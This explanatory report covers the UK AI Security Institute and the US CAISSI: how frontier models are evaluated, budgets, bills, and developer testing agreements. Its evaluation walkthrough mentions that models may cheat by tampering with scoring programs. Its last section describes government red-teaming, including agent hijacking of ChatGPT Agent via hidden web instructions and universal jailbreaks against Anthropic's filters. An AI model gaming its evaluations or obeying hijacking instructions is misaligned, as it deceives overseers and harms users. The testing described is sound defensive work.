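# Government evaluation capacity for frontier AI: access to developers, technical staff and knowledge of Chinese AI

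## What a government AI evaluation body does and what it needs

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests the most capable AI models and advises ministers and officials on what it finds. The two oldest are in the UK and the US. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works at the centre of the British government. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. It has had three names in three years and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body is a regulator. They test models that companies give them access to or that anyone can download.

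These bodies test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model can fall behind the frontier within months as newer ones overtake it. Testing is necessary because the models are general-purpose. The maker of a chess program knows what it does, but a model that can attempt almost any task on a computer may also be able to find holes in a bank's software or correct a mistake in a chemist's synthesis, and its developer finds out by testing it.

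An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some examine how it behaves when acting on its own, and others attack its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. The AI Security Institute does all three, and its research covers how far models can assist a cyber attack and whether one could copy itself, manipulate people or escape human control. It tests models before and after launch. Testing before launch, called pre-deployment testing, is the most useful because the developer can still make changes, but it is also the hardest to arrange.

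### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose that a developer means to release a model in a month and has agreed to let a government body test how much it would help a computer attacker. (The example is invented; the steps are the usual ones.)

An evaluation body first needs access to the model, which can be more or less complete. The developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers send it prompts remotely. The version that customers will get refuses many of the requests that matter, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task, so testers also want a version without the safeguards. They also want the model's written reasoning, where it produces any, and the developer's own test results. Testers also have little time. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the US order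 of June 2026 encourages developers to allow 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

The testers then choose tests or build them. Ready-made question sets cost little, but once the questions and answers are on the internet they end up in training data, and a high score may reflect memorisation. Private tests avoid this problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. For hacking skill, a typical test is a mock computer network with a planted weakness and a secret string of characters that the model can reach only by breaking in. Biology is harder to test this way, because a written exam is a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. Evaluators therefore also run uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it. These studies are slow and expensive,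 and their methods are still unsettled. The draft guide that accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

Next comes elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's full ability, and much of the skill lies here. A model that has to answer in one go is far weaker than the same model in a loop where it can run a command, read the output, take notes and try something else. The testers connect it to a command line and to the tools a human attacker would use, rework its instructions, and give it a generous budget of computing time. They also run each task many times. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

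1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that breaks into the mock network one time in twenty (*p* = 0.05) therefore has about a 64% chance of getting in at least once in twenty attempts. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep retrying. The formula applies only to individual tasks, though. A model that always solves one of twenty different tasks and never solves the other nineteen also averages 5%, but retrying does not improve its results. Because the same average can reflect such different abilities, it matters how evaluators analyse their scores, and NIST has published guidance urging them to use an explicit statistical model.

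Elicitation has no natural end, because testers can prove that a model can do a task but not that it can't. When a model fails, they know only that it failed with the tools and effort they used. Better tools may change the result a month later, which is one reason to keep testing after release.

Scores can mislead in other ways, so testers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. A zero may mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused, or that the mock network crashed. A success can also be false, because a model with internet access may look up a published solution, and one that can reach the scoring program may tamper with it. The US centre's research blog, which appears on its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a post on cheating on evaluations. With thousands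 of long runs to check, testers usually have other models sift the transcripts and then read the suspicious ones themselves. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its main tool for running evaluations, so that outside researchers can use and extend it.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer and to government. The developer needs the findings early, while it can still close a gap in the safeguards, and it may publish some of them in its system card, the document it issues with a model to describe tests, risks and safeguards. Officials need to know what the model could do in the wrong hands and which departments should prepare. The UK institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. The US centre works more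 across agencies, through a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies in the taskforce, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

### Closed and open-weight models

The hypothetical evaluation needed the developer's consent at every step because the model was closed. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps this file on its own machines and lets others use the model remotely. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run, test or retrain it without asking.

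A government can test a closed model after release as an ordinary paying customer. But it then gets the version with safeguards, under the company's terms of use, and the company can see its questions. With an open-weight model, testers can remove the safeguards, run sensitive tests on the government's own computers, and keep the exact version indefinitely.

Open weights give a public tester no access to a model before its release, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. The weights also don't show what data the developer used, what the training cost or what else the company has in its laboratory. These limits matter because several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. The open-weight Chinese models include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which the US centre tested in 2026, according to NIST.

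### Why access, staff and knowledge of Chinese AI are scarce

Evaluation bodies need money. The UK institute has £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. An evaluation body also needs technical staff, access to developers and knowledge of AI built in China, which a budget does not guarantee.

Developers own the models and know the most about them, including where training went wrong and which techniques raise test scores. Sharing access and knowledge with government testers gets them free expert scrutiny, some of it in fields such as chemical weapons where a company can hardly employ its own specialists, and may make legislation look less urgent. But testing takes up engineers' time just before a launch, and the results may make the product look dangerous. A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

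Staff are scarce because the people who can elicit a frontier model's full ability could often help to build one. The companies under test want to hire them too, and can offer salaries and shares that civil service pay scales do not allow. By mid-2026 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists came from this same pool. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In the United States, CIO Dive noted in June 2025 that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised doubts about NIST's capacity.

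No Chinese developer has an agreement with either body. Testers can download Chinese open-weight models and reliably measure what they can do, but only after release. They cannot test models that a company keeps private or is still training. To learn about those, a government needs whatever its intelligence agencies can find out, and it needs people who can read Chinese technical papers and follow the companies and their chip supply, which few good test engineers can do.

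An evaluation body needs access to developers, technical staff and knowledge of Chinese AI, and a shortage of one tends to cause a shortage of another. Researchers accept lower pay at a public body partly because they may get to see unreleased models, and a developer gains little from giving model access to testers who cannot tell it anything new. Knowledge of Chinese AI also depends on access to American models, because measuring how far a Chinese model trails them requires running the same tests on both.

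### Founding and names

Britain was the first country to start building a government body to evaluate AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the taskforce as its core. At the same summit, the American government announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The two institutes have since tested models jointly, and in May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, other governments agreed to join them in a network of such institutes.

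Both bodies have since dropped "Safety" from their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials, and focused it on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the wider reorganisation.

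On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, gave the American institute a new purpose and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the new body differed from the old one.

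The American centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, for a reason unrelated to testing. President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". On 22 September he told the United Nations that American documents would say "Super Intelligence" instead, and on 29 September he signed an order making this executive branch policy, according to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer since revised to comply, gives the order's number as 14434. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its old topic page on AI, had the new title by 30 September. The centre was using the name CAISSI by 24 November, when it published the draft on uplift, so the change came in the eight weeks after the order.

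### Official duties and the limits of both bodies

NIST gives the centre six duties under its current name:

- to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry draw up voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
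- to assess what American and adversary systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands;
- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an outsider can trigger;
- to develop methods and carry out tests together with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
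- to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and to secure US dominance of international standards.

These duties are almost word for word those of June 2025. The only changes are that the list says "SI" instead of "AI" and refers to "NIST staff", rather than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, as the centre's partner on standards. Two of the six duties are largely about foreign systems, which the centre must mostly study without their makers' help. The last duty is a trade and diplomacy task, which fits poorly with the work of a neutral examiner.

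The AI Security Institute describes its job more loosely, as testing leading systems, telling British and allied policymakers what developments to expect, and conducting or funding research into remedies.

Neither body can block a release. If the testers in the invented example find in the third week that the model can break into real networks, they can tell the developer and the government. The developer then decides whether to release it, unless another part of the state uses its own powers to intervene. The European Union has gone further and given its AI Office a legal right to demand access. In Britain, the question of legal powers is now political. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" in October 2026 as calls for regulation grew louder.

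## The US centre's budget measured against its assigned tasks

### What the centre has to spend

The US centre had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, the federal budget year that ended on 30 September. Of that, $10 million came from the annual act that funds the Department of Commerce, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The centre had also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

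The rest came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, announced $10 million for what was then the US AI Safety Institute in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money was to build evaluation tools, test models and write guidance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. An even split adds $5 million in each year, which together with the $10 million from Congress makes $15 million.

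The even split is only an approximation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025 and none in 2026. That transfer is probably part of the loan, and if so, the money was not split evenly between the two years. The loan was due to end with fiscal 2026.

*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) gives the centre's operating budget as $55 million, but that sum covers AI research across the whole of NIST. It comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 act. The statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. The statement is not itself law, but under the act it guides how agencies allocate the money (Congressional Record, 2026). NIST's own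 accounts fit this reading, putting its total for AI in 2026 at $56 million and the centre's base at $11 million.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

Much of the centre's workload comes from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Under the plan, the centre should find out whether models help people build weapons, whether foreign models contain backdoors and how far Chinese developers trail American ones. It should also help write standards for secure government data centres, help shape international standards, and work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making models easier to understand and control.

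As IFP points out, the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so it does not require the centre to do the work or Congress to pay for it. The centre is also taking on other work. In March 2026, for example, it agreed to help GSA develop tests for AI systems that federal agencies are considering using.

### The Institute for Progress cost model

In May 2026 IFP published an estimate of what the centre's assigned tasks would cost. It sorted the tasks in the Action Plan and those Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced in 2025 into four workstreams, and estimated the staff each would need.

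IFP bases its estimate of the cost of one employee on a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest grade on the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover benefits, premises, equipment and other running costs. The result is $351,360, or about $350,000 per employee. Dividing the cost of each of the four workstreams by that figure gives almost exactly a whole number, so the four sums evidently cover only staff.

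| Workstream | Cost per year | Staff implied | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 | Recruit leading researchers, run hackathons, work with DARPA |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | Build tests for weapons risks and backdoors, write security standards |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Test American and foreign models, study AI use abroad |
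| Share findings and coordinate | $10.2m | 29 | Brief agencies, attend standards bodies, work with industry |
| Total | $52.0m | 148 | |

IFP then adds managers and support staff, at one for every six to ten specialists. It adds 10% to the pay bill for other overhead. On that larger base it puts another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With one support post for every ten specialists, the sum is

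$52.0m × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $74.2m

and with one for every six it is $78.7 million. IFP's total is $84 million, so $5 million to $10 million is missing from the steps it describes. Reaching $84 million with the same percentages would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists. IFP also publishes a spreadsheet with the full method, which may account for the difference. Its own wording wavers, though: the summary has "at least $84 million" and the appendix "up to $84M". "Around $80 million" is as much precision as the method supports.

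The table below shows how many staff other budgets would pay for at the same prices. The middle column assumes the whole budget goes to staff at $350,000 each. The right-hand column also covers overhead, contracts and computing at IFP's rates, which raises the cost per person to about $454,000.

| Annual budget | Staff, if all the money goes on staff | Staff, with overhead, contracts and computing |
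|---|---|---|
| $10m | 29 | 22 |
| $15m | 43 | 33 |
| $26m | 74 | 57 |
| $84m | 240 | 185 |

The right-hand column is the realistic one because testers need computers. At these prices, the centre could afford 33 people in 2026, about a fifth of the number IFP thinks it needs for the full list of tasks.

The $26 million row is for IFP's cheaper version, a "limited" centre. It would still run its main tests on new American and foreign models, covering cyber attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, backdoors and Chinese propaganda. It would also do basic research on AI competition and send a small team to international standards bodies. But it would drop the hackathons and the work with DARPA. It could not add AI incidents to industry's response standards or help companies protect their models from theft. It would have little capacity to advise intelligence agencies on what to look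 for abroad, and would play almost no part in a planned centre where banks, utilities and others would report AI-enabled attacks.

With $26 million, the centre could still do most of the testing, though less often and with a narrower set of tests. Much of the argument for $84 million depends on its other tasks and on the view that a single centre should do them all.

### Testing the assumptions

NIST's own hiring plans provide a check on the cost per head. For fiscal 2027 NIST asked for $16.05 million and 34 new posts at the centre. The salaries average about $145,500, a quarter less than IFP assumes. Yet the total comes to $472,000 per post, slightly more than IFP's $454,000, because NIST plans to spend heavily on research contracts, outside services and equipment. Pay and benefits make up less than a third of the increase. NIST also expects the new posts to be vacant for a quarter of the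 first year on average, so the cost per person actually at work would be higher still. IFP's overall price looks about right, even though NIST would divide the money very differently. (Whether NIST can recruit good people at those salaries is another matter.)

IFP may have counted some of NIST's internal running costs twice, because its multiplier of 1.8 already covers them and it adds a further 10% for overhead. Without that 10%, the total falls to between $67 million and $72 million.

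IFP may also have underestimated the staff the centre needs. It expects a finished set of tests to last for many years, so that the people who built it can move on to running it. That seems optimistic for frontier models, because a test no longer distinguishes between the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. If the centre has to keep rebuilding its tests, the 70 people in the largest workstream will not be free to do other work.

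The staff numbers matter most, and they rest on judgement. IFP talked to people at evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. It concedes that teams working on backdoors could grow much larger before extra people stopped being useful, because nobody yet knows how to find backdoors reliably. But it assigns few people to general capability testing, which industry already does well.

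IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend, because testing a given model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

IFP is both an analyst and an advocate on this issue. In April it signed the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which 26 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for more money for NIST and the centre. The signatories included trade groups and companies, such as the Software & Information Industry Association and Workday, so support for more funding extends beyond people worried about AI risk.

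### Other estimates

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo with figures from mid-2025, proposes a "CAISI+" that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. IFP's estimate is towards the lower end of that range. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its director could warn the president and the National Security Council directly in an emergency.

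The bigger difference is that FAS adds $155 million to $275 million in set-up costs. It wants the centre to hold the weights of frontier models on its own machines, because some tests require full access to them. This might take only 128 to 512 advanced chips. But a copy of a leading model's weights would be a target for foreign intelligence services, so FAS calls for an isolated facility able to withstand them and warns that no existing data centre is secure enough. IFP's budget allots 8% to computing, about $5 million a year, which is too little to build such a facility. A centre on that budget would have to keep testing closed models mostly through the developers' own servers, or borrow secure machines from another department.

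Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads the effort to write the centre into law, has suggested a budget of $100 million a year. He has not published a costing. "It is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", he told the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July he told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that he expected the figure to be close to $100 million. Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but did not name a sum, FedScoop reported.

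### The fiscal 2027 request

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, almost exactly the price of IFP's limited centre. The request would add $16 million to the base of $11 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations, with an emphasis on free speech and "American values". *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a later account by NIST officials, shows the centre growing from $11 million to $28 million. It appears to measure the increase from the 2026 budget without first adjusting that budget for inflation.

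NIST proposes to judge the results of the budget increase by the number of test reports on frontier models that it publishes. It promises eight reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, and by 2029 twelve with it and five without it. This is a weak measure because it leaves out confidential tests for other agencies and depends on permission to publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

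IFP objects that officials drew up the request before spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at carrying out cyber attacks than earlier models. The request would still more than double the centre's appropriation in a year when nearly everything else at NIST was due to shrink.

Congress had not settled the matter by December. The House Appropriations Committee's version of the Commerce bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, and the text, also titled *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft awaiting amendment. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level, has funded the government since October and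 was to expire on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027.

The delay hurts the centre more than most agencies because a stopgap at last year's level preserves its $10 million from Congress but not the loan. Unless NIST has found money elsewhere, the centre began fiscal 2027 with about a third less than the $15 million that IFP already considered far too little.

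### The bills to write the centre into law

No statute establishes the centre, which is why Lutnick could change its name and purpose by announcement. Several bills would give it a legal basis, but none would fund it directly. Congress first authorises a programme, often with a maximum sum, and then decides each year how much to appropriate.

Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), before the House Science Committee, has gone furthest. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. The centre's duties would be as broad as they are now. The director would also have to define "covered frontier systems" within 180 days, and the department would have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, staff shortages and the state of competition with foreign adversaries. The bill would allow the centre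 at most 15 experts on special pay. It would expire five years after becoming law, though it authorises money for six budget years.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte had called $20 million "insufficient", and Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it. He did the same with an amendment to lift the cap on experts. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributed the low figure to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. That ceiling was $20 million. Brian Babin, chairman of the committee that approved the bill, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill, and promised to "get that number right" later. The bill, now numbered H.R. 9363, was still awaiting further action in July.

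The $100 million figure also appears in the draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Department of Commerce, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. It would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats oppose overriding state laws, and Transformer judged that this left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. As of July nobody had introduced it, though its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

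Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. The section that would establish the centre gives it 17 functions but no budget. Some of these functions have little to do with testing frontier models, such as examining chip supply chains, studying how AI could help the government fight fraud, and listing occupations that deserve priority for training. A centre with 22 or 33 staff would have to neglect most of the functions.

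The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Arguments against a larger centre

Few politicians argue openly for keeping the centre small, and nobody on the House Science Committee voted against Obernolte's bill. There are still reasons to be wary of increasing its budget rapidly, and some of the people who raise them want the government to do more.

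NIST has had trouble spending its AI money. According to NIST, it had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and committed $38.2 million. It also had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the centre may have done better or worse, but they suggest that a good deal of the money could go unspent for a year or two after a sudden jump to $84 million. Kratsios drew a different lesson from the staff shortage, telling the House committee that bringing talented people into government for a few years is exactly what requires resources, FedScoop reported.

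Funding the centre may also mean less money for other science. The administration's request for 2027 would cut NIST's quantum research by $29.5 million, its biotechnology by $20.4 million and its basic measurement work by $52.9 million. The only programme increase in the NIST request is for the centre. House appropriators restored funding for some of NIST's other programmes but not for its laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the House figure for NIST's research at $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026.

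NIST has less room to pay for a larger centre by moving money within its main research account than IFP suggests. IFP puts the account at about $1.1 billion and says 70% of it is flexible. But Congress assigned $405 million of the account to specific projects in 2026, which left $844 million for the laboratories. It also capped the centre's share at $10 million. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies need the appropriations committees' approval before they take money from programmes that Congress has listed.

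Other proposals would put the money elsewhere. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job. It recommends a new national laboratory, which the Department of Commerce would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business can conflict with a focus on safety. Obernolte's bill would let the commerce secretary study a move, but only within the Commerce Department.

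Transformer raises a more basic doubt about whether more money would make anyone listen to the centre. AI companies and other federal agencies can ignore its findings, and the House Science Committee bill expressly denies it any power to regulate. As a cheaper remedy, the bill would guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

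## The US centre's testing agreements with AI developers

The US centre gets access to models through testing agreements, in which developers voluntarily agree in writing to give it models and information. It cannot order a company to hand over a model. It has announced agreements with five developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024

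The centre had no agreement of its own when Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute shared its results with the centre, SC Media reported. The Biden administration had also collected voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies. The 2024 agreements went further than those commitments, FedScoop noted, because they let the government review the models itself.

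The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each memorandum provides for access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's announcement of 29 August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

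California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill that would have exposed developers of the largest models to penalties for neglecting safety precautions. Jackson reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted testing to happen at the national level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Companies that feared different rules in every state had a reason to help a federal tester succeed.

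By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated both agreements. NIST said this was to bring them into line with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, so the centre must have revised them after the plan appeared in July 2025. NIST did not say which terms had changed. In its 2024 announcement, NIST wrote about safety across "a range of risk areas" and cited President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2026 it emphasised national security and international competition instead, and it did not mention the UK institute, although the centre and the institute did joint work again that summer.

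### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026

The centre announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026, when officials were worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in a cyber attack. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since August 2024, a fast pace for a body whose 2026 budget would pay for about 33 people. But the total appears to include tests after release and other research, so the centre may have examined far fewer models before launch.

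The announcement disappeared from the US government website within a week. On 11 May the link led to an error page and later to the centre's general website, according to Rozen (2026) in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered questions about the removal. The Next Web reported in *The White House is at war with itself* that officials had told the centre's staff to take the page down without explaining why.

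The text of the announcement remained in NIST's e-mail bulletin after the web page was taken down, and Microsoft had published its own account of its agreement on the day of the announcement. Removing the page did not cancel the agreements, but it showed the companies that the centre did not control even its own announcements.

### What the agreements provide

NIST's two announcements omit much that a contract would normally specify. The companies' accounts from September 2025 give some of the missing details, especially about which versions of a model the testers receive.

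NIST said in 2026 that the testers often receive models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, including "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse harmful requests. The company also gave the testers prototypes of safeguards it had not yet launched.

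Neither announcement sets a minimum period of access before a release. The 30-day period in the June 2026 executive order is part of a later, separate request to developers. In practice, the 2025 collaborations ran for months and continued after products launched. Anthropic's engineers were in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases.

Little has been published about what information on training the government receives. CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that the companies had given government researchers access to training data as well as models and filters, but neither company's account mentions training data. Anthropic lists documents on the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on which requests they should block. Testers need these documents to attack the safeguards, but the government would not learn from them how much computing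 power a model took to train or what its developer plans to build next.

The developer and parts of the government receive the test results, but the public has no right to see them. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through the taskforce on national security risks. The taskforce's members include ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies after officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its reports.

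General federal law protects developers' trade secrets, though NIST's announcements do not mention them. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority commits a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information from people who request it. The way testing is done also protects trade secrets, because testers mostly use a closed model through the developer's servers and never hold its weights. The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. This mainly protects the government's secrets, since testers can hardly send questions based on classified knowledge to a company's ordinary servers.

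The announcements set no penalty for a company that withdraws. A developer that stopped cooperating under a memorandum like those of 2024 would not break any law. The centre would lose early access to the company's models and access to versions without safeguards. It would have to test the models after release, with the same access as any other customer.

### What developers gain

Free testing is most valuable to a company when government experts know things that its own staff don't. Anthropic says governments have unusual expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). In some of these fields the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company cannot easily check, for example, whether its model's answer about a chemical weapon would work. A specialist at a national laboratory can read the answer and report how serious the problem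 is without explaining why.

Lutnick has also designated the centre as industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. Without a main contact, a developer might have to repeat the same briefing for the defence, energy and homeland security departments, each with its own forms and security rules. How much this helps depends on whether the rest of the government respects the designation.

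The companies also hope to gain public trust. Microsoft expects its cooperation with the American and British governments to build confidence in advanced AI, according to *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also lists wider adoption of AI among the results of such cooperation. Government testing can serve this purpose only if customers believe the tester would report bad news.

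### Tests of ChatGPT Agent and Claude's filters

The most detailed public example of the centre's work on an American product concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to browse websites and carry out tasks for users. The software of such a product may contain ordinary security holes. The model may also obey hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document that it reads, an attack known as agent hijacking.

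OpenAI gave the centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, which the team used to learn how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then got around those defences by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. They reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

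Without expertise in conventional security, the team might never have found the flaws. It might also have stopped when they looked harmless if it had not understood language models. The example is weaker evidence for testing before release, because the centre found the flaws in a product that people were already using, although early access gave the team a head start.

The centre and the UK institute worked with Anthropic to test a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI systems that monitor for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful content out of a model. The government teams attacked several versions of the filters, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. An answer that gets past a filter may be garbled or incomplete, and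 testers can judge how much harm it would do by comparing it with the output of a helpful-only version, which responds without safeguards.

Anthropic also let the testers see the scores the filters assigned. An outside attacker usually learns only whether a request got through, but a tester who sees the score can tell whether a small change brought the attack closer to success. This makes the search for flaws much faster. Because an outsider might need far longer to find the same flaws, counting them overstates the danger to the public.

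The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests from the filters, and Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account in September 2025. The company does not separate the American team's findings from the British team's, so it is unclear how much the US centre contributed.

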